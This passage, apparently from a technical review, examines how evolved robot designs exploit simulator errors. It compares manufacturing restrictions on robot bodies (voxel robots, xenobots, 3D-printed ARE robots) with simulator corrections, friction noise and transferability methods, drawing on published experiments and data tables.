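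Slowing the simulated motion to prevent exploits did not prevent the shuffle. Each command lasted 1.1 seconds, long enough for a bladder to fill and the material to settle. As with Golem, slow motion did not correct the friction. The simulated outer voxels could switch their friction coefficient between 0.0001 and 2, so they could slide almost freely and then grip firmly. Inflating a real foot on wood raised its coefficient only from 0.56 to 0.70. Shah and colleagues report that simulated robots slid unrealistically when friction was too low, and the wide range allowed in simulation probably made the shuffle possible.

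### Robots made of frog cells

The best-known robots from a voxel simulator are made of living tissue. Kriegman's thesis describes xenobots, which he and his colleagues built in 2020 from stem cells of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. The active material was heart muscle, and the passive material was ectoderm, the embryonic tissue that forms skin. An evolutionary algorithm chose the body's shape and the arrangement of the two tissues.

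Heart muscle cells contract by themselves, so an engineer cannot command each one, and a simulation cannot predict exactly when each will contract. The researchers therefore applied a robustness filter, which kept only the evolved designs that still performed when the timing of their contractions varied at random. They also applied a buildability filter, which kept only designs they could make from tissue.

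Kriegman found that evolution can produce bodies that steady their motion even when the control is completely random. Averaging could explain this. If each of n muscle cells contributes an independent random push with mean p and standard deviation s, the total push has mean np and standard deviation s√n. The variation relative to the mean is s/(p√n), so a body with 100 muscle cells is ten times steadier than a body with one. This works only if the body's shape gives the pushes a common direction. Otherwise, p is close to zero and the body jitters in place.

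The robustness filter, like the noise in Golem's simulator, selects against designs that depend on exact conditions, in this case a precise rhythm. It does little about a consistent error, such as wrong friction with the dish. Kriegman describes the results as living systems with the predicted behaviours, which is a looser standard than a match in speed or path.

### Vibration in simulated voxel robots

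Voxel robots often evolve to vibrate along the floor. In *Biodiversity in Evolved Voxel-based Soft Robots*, Medvet, Bartoli and colleagues (2021) evolved bodies on a grid of up to 5 × 5 cells, with a small neural network in each voxel. They watched recordings of 5,200 robots and sorted them by behaviour: 1,944 did nothing useful, 1,215 crawled, 1,049 galloped and 992 vibrated. Vibrating robots made up about 30% of those that moved. These robots resembled crawlers but moved so fast that the researchers could hardly tell which parts were touching the ground.

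Vibration was also effective in simulation. In the final populations, legged crawlers were the fastest group, and compact vibrating robots were second. Medvet and colleagues expected the vibrating robots to be slower if built, but they did not build any.

Vibration may evolve so often for two reasons. The score did not include energy use, so a gait that wasted energy scored no lower for it. The controllers also made fast rhythms more likely, since each voxel's network received signals that its neighbours had sent one time step earlier. At 60 steps per second, two neighbours can reverse each other's signals at every step, which produces 30 cycles per second without any clock in the program.

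A voxel's springs in this simulator respond most strongly to commands near their natural frequency, which is 8 Hz by default. Their default damping ratio is 0.3, where a ratio of 1 would stop the vibration without overshoot. A rhythmic command at the natural frequency moves a simple spring 1/(2 × 0.3), or about 1.7, times as far as a slow command of the same size. The program also changes the springs' resting lengths instantly, while a real pneumatic cube changes size only as air flows through a tube.

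Medvet and colleagues reported the vibration in 2021 but did not suppress it. Ferigo, Iacca and colleagues, including Medvet, did so in *Totipotent neural controllers for modular soft robots* (2025). They considered high-frequency vibration unrealistic, so they let the controller issue a new command only every fifteenth step, or four times a second. The controller therefore cannot impose a rhythm faster than 2 Hz. The springs still ring after each command, but at their default settings the ringing falls to about 2% of its initial size in the quarter of a second before the next command.

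Evidence from jointed robots supports sending commands less often. *Tune to Learn* (2026) transferred controllers from simulation to real jointed robots, and the share that failed by jittering fell from 21.8% to 5.0% when the command rate dropped from 100 to 10 per second. The joints had more time to settle, so the controller had fewer chances to amplify a disturbance by reacting to it. The largest improvement came between 50 and 20 commands per second, which suggests that a voxel robot might not need a limit as low as four per second.

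Some fast gaits also work on physical robots, so fast motion is not always a simulator exploit. *Automated design of soft-rigid hybrid robots for dynamic locomotion* (2026) describes a program that optimised a robot's soft body, internal skeleton and timing together, arriving at a frequency of 10 Hz. When the researchers built the robot and tested it at different frequencies, with five trials at each, it travelled fastest at 11 Hz, followed by 12 and 10 Hz. The piezoelectric robot moved forwards fastest at about 14 Hz in both simulation and experiment. A limit of four commands per second would have excluded both gaits, even though the simulators had predicted them well.

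### Newer voxel hardware

Builders now have more kinds of physical voxel to choose from. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* cites Legrand and colleagues (2023) as an example of soft robots with pneumatic polymer chambers, and predicts that such advances will narrow the gap between simulation and reality. *Generative Evolutionary Design of Voxel-Based Soft Robots with Provable Optimality* (2026) cites papers on reconfigurable voxel robots made of several materials, and on miniature untethered ones that use hydrogel, a water-filled polymer.

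A voxel that works without a tube would remove the silicone kit's surface-access rule, so evolution could put muscles anywhere in the body. Reconfigurable voxels would make it easier to test many bodies, as magnetic connectors did for EMERGE. Even with both improvements, someone would still have to measure how the underside of a soft cube grips the floor for each new material used in the simulator.

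## How are manufacturing rules applied to 3D-printed bodies, and what do they exclude?

Kits and lattices make bodies buildable by limiting evolution to standard parts. A 3D printer can make a much wider range of shapes, but not every shape, so a program has to check each body before it is printed. The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, a collaboration between British and Dutch universities, developed such checks while trying to evolve robots that machines would also print and assemble.

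### A printed skeleton with clip-on organs

Hale, Buchanan and colleagues introduced the system in *The ARE Robot Fabricator*. Evolution determines the shape of a plastic skeleton and the positions of ready-made parts, which the project calls organs. Every robot has a head organ with the computer and battery. The other organs are wheels, sensors and, in later versions, powered joints for legs and free-rolling castors. Each skeleton fits only one robot, but the organs are reusable, like the modules of EMERGE.

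*Practical hardware for evolvable robots* (Angus, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) describes the full assembly process. The printer builds the skeleton from the bottom up, leaving a socket for the head. A robot arm pushes the head into the socket from above, then pulls the skeleton off the printer by the head and places it on a stand. The arm clips each organ onto a printed mounting point, draws a coiled cable out of the organ and plugs it into the head. The robot then receives its controller wirelessly.

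Printing a skeleton takes hours, and Hale and colleagues warn that trying to assemble an impossible body could damage the organs or the machinery, so they test every design before printing it. They suggest that the test could also reject buildable but useless robots, such as one that has to react to its surroundings but has no sensor.

### One body through the tests

In *Evolution of Diverse, Manufacturable Robot Body Plans*, Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues (2020) stored each body as a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network. The network takes the coordinates of each cell in a three-dimensional grid and the cell's distance from the centre, and its outputs determine whether the cell belongs to the skeleton or to a region for organs (wheels or sensors). The program then keeps the largest connected piece of skeleton and places one organ wherever an organ region meets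 its surface.

The finished body then goes through five tests:

| Test | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | The network has produced some plastic | Organs need something to clip onto |
| Head | The skeleton touches the head | The head has a fixed position, and the plastic may form elsewhere |
| Collision | No organ overlaps the skeleton or another organ | Solid parts cannot share a space |
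| Clip direction | No clip points downwards | The printer would have to support the clip with extra plastic, which would obstruct it |
| Gripper access | The arm has a clear path to each clip | The arm has to push the organ into place |

An invented example is a body with three wheels and two sensors. It has a skeleton that touches the head, so it passes the first two tests. One wheel overlaps a bulge in the plastic and fails the collision test. The clip for one sensor points at the floor, and the other sensor is under a plastic shelf that blocks the gripper. A program that rejects faulty bodies would discard the whole design because of these three organs.

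Buchanan and colleagues also tried repairing bodies by deleting each faulty organ and keeping the rest. The repaired example passes all five tests, but it has two wheels and no sensors, so it fails a separate requirement that a useful robot have at least one of each. The repair does not change the stored network, so the offspring may inherit the same faults.

### How many bodies pass

To find out how common buildable bodies are, Buchanan and colleagues generated 20,000 random bodies, 15 times over. They compared random sampling with novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm that rewards bodies for being different instead of for performing well. The search described each body by six numbers: its width, depth and height, and its amounts of skeleton, wheels and sensors. A body's novelty was its average distance, on these measures, from the 15 bodies most similar to it.

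Plain novelty search ignored the manufacturing tests. In one variant, the program repaired each body before measuring its novelty, so the repair influenced which bodies had offspring. In another, it repaired the bodies only after evolution had finished. Each method produced 20,000 bodies per run, some of them duplicates. The percentages below are shares of the distinct bodies, and the numbers of useful bodies follow from them:

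| Method | Distinct bodies | Buildable | Buildable, with a wheel and a sensor | Number of these | Their average novelty (× 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 14,551 | 6.8% | 2.2% | 320 | 10.8 |
| Novelty search | 9,827 | 11.3% | 1.8% | 177 | 18.8 |
| Repair during evolution | 9,704 | 56.3% | 3.5% | 340 | 13.7 |
| Repair after evolution | 9,917 | 52.1% | 2.2% | 218 | 17.3 |

Repair during evolution produced five times as many buildable bodies as plain novelty search, but only about doubled the share of bodies that were buildable and also had a wheel and a sensor. This is because repair deletes organs, and a bare skeleton attached to a head passes every test. Only 6% of the buildable bodies from repair during evolution had a wheel and a sensor, compared with about a third of those from random sampling. The bodies that remained unbuildable after repair had no skeleton or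 a skeleton that did not touch the head, and deleting organs cannot fix either fault.

Random sampling also found almost as many useful bodies as repair during evolution (320 against 340), without an evolutionary algorithm. But repair produced more varied bodies, which scored 27% higher on novelty. The scores are fairly comparable because the two groups are about the same size.

Plain novelty search produced the most varied useful bodies but the fewest of them. Their higher novelty may partly reflect the smaller group, since removing bodies from a group tends to increase the distance between the rest. Buchanan and colleagues suggest that repair reduced variety because the population stagnated among simple robots with few organs, which were easy to make.

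### Starting evolution with buildable bodies

Even the smallest group was large enough to start a second round of evolution. Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Bootstrapping Artificial Evolution to Design Robots for Autonomous Fabrication*, using organs that included joints and castors. They changed the program so that it always began with a layer of skeleton around the head, which made the first two tests unnecessary. The program also deleted any organ that failed one of the other three tests, so every body met the project's rules for buildability.

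Each run generated 30,000 bodies, either at random or with novelty search. In a typical random run, about 28,500 bodies had no wheels and only two or three had two wheels. Novelty search produced about 420 with two wheels. From each set, the researchers kept the bodies with at least one sensor and one motor, sorted them into 100 groups of similar bodies and picked one at random from each group.

Each of these 100 bodies then had up to 1,000 trials to learn a controller. In each trial, the simulated robot had 60 seconds to reach a beacon in an arena two metres square. The arena was empty, had a wall across the middle, or was an "escape room" with gaps that the robot had to fit through. The table gives the median number of bodies that reached the beacon over 15 repetitions:

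| Arena | Bodies from random sampling | Bodies from novelty search |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 4 | 7 |
| Escape room | 3.5 | 4 |
| Middle wall | 1 | 2 |

Finally, Buchanan and colleagues evolved bodies and controllers together, starting from either the novelty-search bodies or a random population. Starting from the novelty-search bodies led to higher scores and took fewer trials to converge in the empty arena and the one with a middle wall, but made no difference in the escape room. They suggest that the robots were too large for the escape room and got stuck on the walls, in which case choosing better among equally bulky bodies would not have helped much.

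The novelty-search population was more varied, which probably explains most of its advantage. It also contained only bodies with a sensor and a motor, which may not have been true of the random population. These results do not show that starting with buildable bodies is better than starting with unbuildable ones, because the program deleted faulty organs from both populations.

The researchers printed the skeletons of three evolved robots but did not test how the robots moved, because the organs were still in development. The robot that performed best in simulation was top-heavy and fell over, then drove with its wheel and steered with its joint. Its score therefore depended on how the simulator handled the fall and the contact between the plastic body and the floor, and the manufacturing tests check neither.

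### How a headphone cable limits the length of a leg

Angus and colleagues found that each hardware decision excluded some bodies, often for reasons unrelated to shape. They connected the organs with headphone cables because a robot arm can easily insert the plugs. The round plugs fit at any rotation, and their tapered tips tolerate slight misalignment. But the cables' unusually high resistance, about 1 ohm, limited how many joints a leg could have.

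A current of I amperes through a resistance of R ohms loses IR volts. The head supplies the organs with 7.2 volts and their electronics need 5, so Angus and colleagues allow a loss of 2 volts. In a leg with two joints, the cable of the outer joint plugs into the inner joint. The first cable therefore carries the current for both joints, and the second carries only the outer joint's current. If the inner joint draws I₁ and the outer joint I₂, the voltage lost on the way to the outer joint is

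(I₁ + I₂) + I₂ = I₁ + 2I₂,

which must not exceed 2. If the inner joint draws 1 ampere, the outer one can draw only half an ampere. If the loss is too great, the electronics in the outer joint reset and the leg malfunctions.

A third joint would add 3I₃ to the loss. The project's circuits can limit the current of each joint to as little as 0.33 amperes, which weakens the joint. Three joints at this setting would lose 0.33 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 1.98 volts, almost the whole allowance, and a fourth would raise the loss to 3.3 volts. Under heavy loads, motors at the lowest setting also repeat the same movement without completing it. The project allowed no more than two joints in a chain, which excludes snakes and any leg with a hip, a knee and an ankle.

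If the cable had a tenth of the resistance, the same calculation would give a loss of only 0.7 volts for six joints at the lowest setting. The joints would draw 1.98 amperes in total, just within the 2 amperes that a pair of sockets in the head can supply. Six weak joints might not support a walking robot, but the example shows that the choice of cable ruled out many bodies.

The 2-ampere limit also restricts the number of legs. The head has eight sockets in four pairs, but a two-jointed leg strong enough to bear the robot's weight needs more than 1 ampere. Each pair can therefore power only one such leg, so a robot can have at most four.

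The battery would have ruled out many more bodies without extra electronics. It supplies 6 volts and has an internal resistance of about 0.3 ohms, so its output falls below 5 volts at about 3.5 amperes. The computer and other internal parts need about 1 ampere, which leaves enough for two joints at full power. Angus and colleagues added voltage regulators that keep working until the battery's output drops to about 3 volts, which raised the limit to about 10 amperes.

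These rules can prevent one kind of physics exploit. A simulator with unlimited electrical power could give a high score to a robot with 12 strong legs, just as one without a torque limit can favour joints stronger than any motor. A rule that allows only four legs excludes the 12-legged robot without simulating the battery. But the rule does not correct the simulator's predictions for the remaining robots. As a robot moves, the changing load on its motors makes the voltage rise and fall, which changes how the motors behave. Angus and colleagues expect this effect to be difficult to model accurately.

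They distinguish this problem from the reality gap. They call the set of bodies that the hardware can build and run reliably the viable phenotype space. A better simulator may predict the behaviour of these bodies more accurately, but expanding the set requires changing the hardware.

### A narrow margin and a flat underside

The printer and the arm also restricted the skeleton. The printer's plate is 280 millimetres square, and the base for the head takes up about 130 millimetres of its width, leaving a margin of 75 millimetres on each side, or about four grid cells. Each mounting point for an organ takes up 20 by 38 millimetres of this area. The printer can build up to 250 millimetres high, but the space above the head and every clip must stay empty so that the arm can reach them.

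Overhangs are also restricted. If a surface slopes at less than 45 degrees to the horizontal, the printer has to build a scaffold under it, and the automatic system cannot remove the scaffold. The program therefore had to avoid such overhangs or fill the space beneath them with a slope.

The printer also builds on a flat plate, so one side of every skeleton is flat. The arm inserts the head from above, so the flat side has to be the underside. If the skeleton were printed upside down or on its side, the underside would not have to be flat, but Angus and colleagues explain that this would have required a major redesign of the arm's assembly process, the head and the connections. Inserting the head from above therefore excludes every body with an organ clipped to its underside or a ridge printed there.

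A ground robot's underside is especially important because it determines the body's clearance and how wheels and legs meet the terrain. Its shape could also help the robot get over obstacles. Evolution had more freedom in the upper part of the body, where extra plastic or another wheel was seldom useful.

One of the program's own rules made this worse by putting a ring of plastic around every head, so that organs always had somewhere to attach. Together with the narrow margin, this rule led evolution to produce many flat, ring-shaped robots with little variation. A few robots were different, including one with a plastic wedge that nudged it around the corners of obstacles, so it didn't have to sense them.

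Angus and colleagues conclude that the remaining freedom suited the task poorly, which greatly reduced evolution's ability to produce useful adaptations. Their evidence is qualitative. They do not report how many robots were ring-shaped, or compare the results with those from hardware that leaves the underside free. But they did build and use the system, and they present it as a source of lessons rather than a design to copy.

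### Rejecting, repairing and penalising

A program can apply a manufacturing rule by giving every unbuildable body the lowest score, so that it has no offspring. Angus and colleagues object that this cuts off lines of descent. If the path from one good body to a better one goes through an unbuildable body, evolution cannot follow it. A few surviving lines may then take over the population.

Buchanan and colleagues judge that repair preserves more variety than rejection but weakens the link between a stored design and the resulting body. If the program has deleted a wheel because its clip points slightly downwards, a mutation that changes the wheel's rotation has no effect, but one that turns the clip slightly upwards makes the whole wheel appear. This makes it hard to improve a good robot in small steps. The comparison rests partly on experience with the system, since they measured two kinds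 of repair but did not test rejection during evolution.

If an encoding can describe only buildable bodies, as Golem's does, no designs have to be rejected or repaired. Angus and colleagues mention a system that encoded robots as the steps for building them from glued cubes, and 96% of its 500 robots were feasible. They warn that such encodings allow less varied shapes.

In their work on starting populations, Buchanan and colleagues ruled out the milder option of lowering an unbuildable robot's score, because such a robot could not be made at all. That reason is decisive if evolution has to test physical robots, but in simulation a program can still score an unbuildable body and use it as a step towards a buildable one.

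Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied a penalty of this kind in *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization*. They used reinforcement learning instead of evolution, with one neural network editing the body and another controlling it. The method treats the two as players in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and takes the follower's likely response into account. If b stands for the settings of the body network, c for those of the control network and J for the score, the body network follows the slope

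dJ/db = ∂J/∂b + (∂J/∂c)(dc/db).

The first term is the direct effect of changing the body, and the second is the effect of the controller adapting to the new body. BodyGen, the earlier method that Dai and colleagues used for comparison, leaves out the second term.

The penalty applied only to the body network and increased with the number of body parts and their total mass. The researchers tested three strengths on a simulated crawling robot:

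| Penalty strength | Method | Performance | Body parts | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stackelberg | 11,048 | 16.4 | 1.71 |
| 0 | BodyGen | 9,099 | 13.7 | 1.57 |
| 1 | Stackelberg | 7,893 | 13.7 | 1.59 |
| 1 | BodyGen | 6,531 | 9.7 | 1.32 |
| 10 | Stackelberg | 6,825 | 8.3 | 0.94 |
| 10 | BodyGen | 5,372 | 7.5 | 0.93 |

With the Stackelberg method, the strongest penalty halved the number of parts and reduced mass by 45%, but it also reduced performance by 38%. Most of this loss already occurred at a penalty strength of 1, which reduced performance by 29% and the number of parts by only 17%.

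Simpler bodies do not fully explain the loss in performance. Without a penalty, BodyGen's robots performed 15% better than the Stackelberg robots at a penalty strength of 1, despite having the same average number of parts and nearly the same mass. Robots of that size can therefore crawl faster than the ones found with the penalty. The penalty may have led the search to worse arrangements of the same number of parts, or made it converge on a design too early.

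Dai and colleagues call this a manufacturability penalty, but the number of parts and their mass are only rough indications of how easy a robot is to make. A light robot with eight parts could still have no room for a motor, or a joint that the gripper cannot reach. The researchers ran all their experiments in the MuJoCo physics simulator and left transfer to real robots for future work, so they did not test whether the penalised bodies were easier to build.

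## Does restricting the body prevent exploits better than improving the simulator?

No published experiment seems to compare restricting the body with improving the simulator on the same robots, so the evidence comes from studies that changed one and kept the other fixed. These studies suggest that restrictions are good at excluding unbuildable bodies but do little about errors in simulated friction and contact. Correcting the simulator can deal with those errors, but only if the correction covers the physics the robots are exploiting.

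### The case for restricting the body

Restricting the body takes little computation. A program can check whether a motor fits before it simulates a body, so each rejected body saves a trial, whereas a more accurate simulator usually makes every trial slower. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Co-Optimized Soft Robot Crawlers* (Schaff, Sedal and colleagues, 2023) states that detailed simulations of soft materials can run hundreds of times slower than real time. At 200 times slower, a 20-second trial takes more than an hour. A search with 100,000 such trials, about as many as one Golem run, would take over 12 years on one processor.

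A kit also reduces the amount of modelling. In *Soft Robots Learn to Crawl*, Schaff, Sedal and Walter (2022) searched 6,972 soft robots, each with a disk and three to six identical legs. Preparing a fast model of every robot would have taken too long, so they prepared a fast model of one leg and attached copies of it to the disk. This shortcut would not have worked if the search could have reshaped each leg.

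Restrictions can also exclude errors that nobody has noticed, as when the kit excluded the imaginary robot Ghost, whose legs swung through one another.

However, measurements of the parts are not enough to fully predict how a whole robot will behave, and the parts themselves vary. The modules in *Holistic Optimization of Modular Robots* came from several versions of the hardware, and some newer joints had longer housings, which could lead to collisions or unexpected torques. A real joint's zero position could also differ from its position in the model. An error of one degree at the base of a one-metre arm moves the tip by about 17 millimetres.

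Robots built from known parts can still fall well short of their simulated scores. *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* (2024) reports tests of four evolved robots built from real modules. Each ran ten times on flat ground and ten times on rugged ground, and their average scores were much lower than in simulation. In *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (2024), the physical robots could not move as strongly or as fast as their simulated versions. The paper proposes to fix this by alternating between measuring the hardware and improving the simulator, so even buildable robots can need a better simulator to be scored accurately.

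### The case for improving the simulator

Correcting the simulator changes the scores of all designs, including the buildable ones that a kit allows. Golem's Arrow and Pusher consisted entirely of printable parts and ready-made motors, yet the physical robots travelled less than half as far as their simulated versions, apparently because their limbs slipped. A better friction model could have lowered their scores before anyone printed them.

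Correcting a simulator can also raise the score of a good robot that it underrates. A restriction on the body will bring that robot to the top only if it happens to exclude every robot ranked above it.

*Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024), the report of a 2023 workshop, concludes that more sophisticated physics engines help within a limited domain but do not generalise. This partly supports restricting the body, because a kit of standard parts is a limited domain.

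Contact is still a weak point for simulators. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveys simulators that also calculate how a small change in a design would alter the result. These calculations need smooth behaviour, but real contacts start and stop abruptly. The survey classifies methods by the unrealistic mathematical assumption each makes to get around this.

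A good simulated score also doesn't make a robot buildable. In *Bridging Language and Physics*, the language model GPT-5 designed flexible robots with segmented bodies and tendons for 14 tasks, such as pushing a button or climbing stairs. A program loaded each design into a simulator, tried the actuators, and looked for faults such as rapid oscillation or an actuator that had no effect. About 96% of the designs passed the simulated feasibility checks. After training, about 27% could do their task.

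Some designs that performed well were still impossible to build. The simulator let tendons pass through body parts, and it let actuators have very large gear ratios without adding volume, weight or heat. Some simulated actuators therefore delivered more power for their size than almost any real one. The researchers built three of the robots, which caught or grasped objects as they had in simulation. All three tasks provided a large base with room for motors, so these robots avoided the worst of the actuator problem.

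Either remedy could deal with tendons that cross a body part. A rule could reject any robot that has one. This takes only a quick geometric check, but it excludes robots whose cable could go around the part. A better simulator could route the cable that way and keep those robots in the search, but it would have to model the extra length and friction. The researchers call for more restrictive modelling of actuators and transmissions, which would combine the two remedies.

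### Noise and predicted errors

A third approach changes how the search uses the scores and leaves the kit and the physics alone. Jakobi and colleagues tested an early version in 1995 by adding noise to a carefully measured simulation of a wheeled robot. Jakobi later used noise to mask the parts of a simulation that were likely to transfer poorly. Roboticists now often use a related method called domain randomisation, which randomly sets physical properties such as friction for each trial. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), a study of evolved controllers for small wheeled robots, still cites the 1995 work for the claim that validated simulations with adequate noise reduce the reality gap.

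An example with invented numbers shows how noise removes some exploits. One crawler travels 60 cm if the friction coefficient is exactly 0.8 and 10 cm otherwise, while another always travels 40 cm. A search that fixes the coefficient at 0.8 returns the first crawler. If the search instead varies the coefficient so that it differs from 0.8 in nine trials out of ten, the first crawler averages 15 cm and the search returns the second. Like Golem's noise, varying the coefficient does little about a consistent error, such as a real floor that sticks to the robot in a way that no coefficient can reproduce.

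Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013), in *The Transferability Approach*, tried to predict which solutions would transfer to a real robot. They hypothesised that the most efficient solutions in simulation often exploit phenomena that the simulator models badly. Their method tests a few solutions on the robot and uses the results to estimate the simulator's error for the others. The search then treats a high simulated score and a low predicted error as separate goals. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, describe this as making the optimisation algorithm aware of the simulation's limits.

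The imaginary robot Buzzer scores 70 in simulation and 5 in reality, while Walker scores 40 and 35, so their errors are 65 and 5. If the method predicts these errors accurately, an engineer can see that Walker is the better choice, even though the kit allows both robots and nobody has corrected the simulated friction. In effect, the method restricts the search by predicted error instead of by ease of manufacture, so it targets exploits directly.

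*Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020) explains that the predictions depend on real tests and improve as the tests accumulate. Koos and colleagues developed the method for controllers, which a researcher can load onto the same robot one after another, but each test of an evolved body requires a new robot.

### Soft crawlers in two simulators

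Schaff and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether a more accurate simulator improves transfer when the parts stay the same. Their robot had a disk with eight places for legs, each leg a silicone actuator that bends when inflated. Every leg connected to one of three pressure regulators, so legs on the same regulator bent together. With three to six legs, there are 41,202 possible arrangements, or 6,972 if those that differ only in how the regulators are numbered are counted once.

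A reinforcement learning program chose the body and its controller together. It first tried all the bodies equally, then gradually concentrated on those that crawled furthest forward in 20 seconds. The controller had no sensors, so the robot could not react if a leg slipped.

The full simulator divided each leg into many small elements and calculated the forces among them. To make it faster, the researchers recorded how legs deform, described the motion as a mixture of a few typical shapes, and calculated the forces in only a sample of the elements. They prepared two versions of this simplified model, one with an error tolerance of 0.001 for the forces and a rougher one with a tolerance of 0.0032.

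They trained robots in both versions, sometimes with a fixed friction coefficient of 1.2 and sometimes with a random value between 0.65 and 1.3 for each trial. Then they built the resulting robots and tested them on a silicone mat, a foam board and a plastic table, normally with five trials on each surface. The four settings produced different gaits:

| Simulator | Friction in training | Behaviour of the robots |
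|---|---|---|
| More accurate | Fixed | The best pivoted on asymmetrically placed legs and slid forward in bursts |
| More accurate | Random | Took fewer, longer steps, which friction affected less in simulation but which failed more easily in reality |
| Rougher | Fixed | Usually travelled further in simulation than in reality |
| Rougher | Random | One robot mixed several kinds of step and was the most consistent across surfaces |

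The average transfer error, the difference between simulated and real forward progress, was similar in all four settings. Neither the more accurate model nor the random friction noticeably changed it when the researchers combined the results from all three surfaces. The errors varied widely between surfaces, which would make a modest benefit hard to detect.

Schaff and colleagues identify stick-slip as the main cause of the disagreement. If a real foot changes from gripping to sliding at the wrong moment, the robot does not move forward. If the foot grips too hard, the robot may flip over.

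This explains why the more accurate simulator helped so little. It modeled the legs more accurately, but both versions used the same simplified law of friction for the floor. Randomizing friction changed only the coefficient in that law, as did the search for friction values that might explain why silicone voxel robots crawled backwards. The experiment is therefore good evidence that refining one part of a simulator does not compensate for errors in another, but weak evidence about what a better contact model would achieve.

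However, Schaff and colleagues found that transfer error was lowest when they trained a robot in the more accurate simulator, with friction fixed at a known value, and tested it on a surface with similar friction. The closest match among the test surfaces was the foam board, which had a measured friction coefficient of 1.44. On the board, two of the five best robots trained this way came within 0.9 cm of their simulated distance, allowing for the spread between trials. The best of the five travelled 2.3 times as far as a robot designed by an expert.

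The other surfaces were less suitable for testing the benefit of random friction. The mat's coefficient was about 0.60, slightly below the training range, and the table's was about 2.64, twice the range's upper limit. A robot that had learned to cope with the whole range could still fail on the table.

Comparing the two simulators also tested for exploitation without any hardware. When the researchers ran prepared leg movements in both versions, the positions differed only slightly. But gaits optimised in the rougher version performed very differently in the more accurate one. In one case, the average speeds differed by more than 0.4 cm per second, or 8 cm over a full trial. These errors were about as large as those between the rougher simulator and reality. A fault that hardly affects ordinary movements can therefore have a large effect once a search has selected movements that benefit from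 it, and a few routine checks may not reveal it.

Schaff and colleagues also fixed the body and trained only the controller, once with the expert's design and once with the best body from the earlier search. In most cases, the gaits were slower and transferred less well than those from the search over bodies and controllers together. Each fixed body had only one training run, and longer training might have helped. But limiting the search to a single buildable body evidently did not make the simulated score reliable.

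### Real bricks and a corrected simulator

Nehme and colleagues corrected a simulator in many more ways, again for a fixed kit. Their AI coding agents could use 132 types of part and, in some tasks, a printed part of their own design. A program rejected any robot that used more parts than the kit contained or had overlapping bricks, incorrectly spaced gears, or a cable too short to reach its plug. A second check tested whether any axles could slide out.

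These rules made the robots buildable but did not make their simulated scores reliable. The first simulator used public data about the parts, with estimates where data were missing. Of 22 initial designs, 15 passed in this simulator, and all 15 then failed on the real course.

The AI model Opus 5.5 then revised the simulator, starting by asking the researchers to run bench tests. They hung weights on a pin that holds two beams together by friction and found that it resisted a torque of 4.5 newton millimetres. The first simulator had assumed 24.5, which made simulated joints of this kind more than five times as strong as the real ones. The researchers also tilted the course board until a plain brick began to slide. This happened at 23 degrees, which gives a friction coefficient of tan 23°, or 0.42.

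The agent also added effects that the first simulator lacked, such as studs that peel apart, loose gears that slip and a supply voltage that sags under load. It fitted these to films of real runs, and kept a change only if it reproduced the outcomes in one set of films and then in a second set. The revised simulator predicted 35 of 38 real runs correctly, including nine of the ten in the second set.

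The agents then designed new robots, and the researchers built every design that passed. The obstacles had three levels of difficulty:

| Simulator and task | Designs that passed in simulation | Designs that crossed for real |
|---|---|---|
| Public part data, initial designs | 15 | 0 |
| Revised, level 1 | 39 | 30 (77%) |
| Revised, level 2 | 28 | 19 (68%) |
| Revised, level 3 | 19 | 8 (42%) |
| Revised, all levels | 86 | 57 (66%) |
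| Levels 1 and 2, after redesign | 67 | 62 (93%) |

Before any redesign, 73% of the designs at the two easier levels crossed. The improvement from none of 15 to 57 of 86 is too large to be luck. If each of the first 15 robots had a 66% chance of crossing, the probability of all of them failing would be less than one in ten million. But the revised simulator may not have caused the whole improvement, because the robots before and after the revision were different designs. To isolate the simulator's effect, the researchers would have had to run the same design process on the same obstacles with each simulator, then build the winners of both.

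The revised simulator predicted the real outcome for 20 of the 22 initial designs. However, the agent had fitted it using films of those same robots, so the test shows only that the simulator could reproduce failures already in its fitting data. The 66% is better evidence because the agent did not use the new designs to fit the simulator.

The rise from 73% to 93% is an even weaker test of the simulator. For each of the 18 failures at levels 1 and 2, the researchers showed films of what went wrong to the agent that had designed the robot. The agent could adjust its own copy of the simulator and then redesign the robot, which the researchers tested on the same course. In 13 of the 18 cases, the new robot crossed. In one case, the films showed spoked wheels spinning against a ridge. The agent lowered the friction between hard plastic and the ridge from 0.39 to 0.30 and replaced the wheels with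 wheel-legs driven by a worm gear. The new robot crossed, but nobody tested whether it would have done so without the change to the simulator. Nehme and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the agents redesigning the robots after watching them fail.

The percentages also leave out some errors. The researchers built only designs that passed in simulation, so they could not tell how many good robots the revised simulator rejected. A very strict simulator could be right about nearly all of the few designs it passed but reject most of the useful ones, just as an overly narrow kit can exclude them. A design also counted as a success if it crossed in any of up to three tries.

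An evolutionary algorithm might have exploited the revised simulator more often than the agents did. The agents' instructions stated that someone would build their robots and that battery level and tyre slip would vary, so the agents could avoid fragile designs that scored well, whereas an evolutionary algorithm selects designs only by their score. The genetic algorithm that searched the full inventory passed none of the tasks with the agents' budget of 30 simulations, so there were no evolved robots to compare.

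Even with these reservations, the first result is strong evidence against relying on buildability alone. All 15 designs used real parts in permitted ways, but their scores were misleading.

### Short and long wings

In *Sim2real gap is non-monotonic with robot complexity* (2019), Rosser, Kok and colleagues changed the body while keeping the simulator and control pattern fixed. They evolved wings for high lift, low driving power and low torque, and measured how well the simulator predicted their lift.

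The simulator represented a wing as a row of flat blades with elastic joints between them. It calculated the force on each blade from the blade's current motion but left out wake capture, the effect of a wing meeting air it disturbed on the previous stroke. The researchers built each wing from a carbon-fibre rod, ribs on steel springs and a thin plastic film. Each wing weighed about one gram, cost about $1 in materials and took two hours to assemble. They mounted the wing on a force sensor and flapped it five times a second.

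They tested 16 wings, of which 13 had evolved and three were their own designs for comparison. For each wing, they calculated

D = (L_real − L_sim) / L_max,

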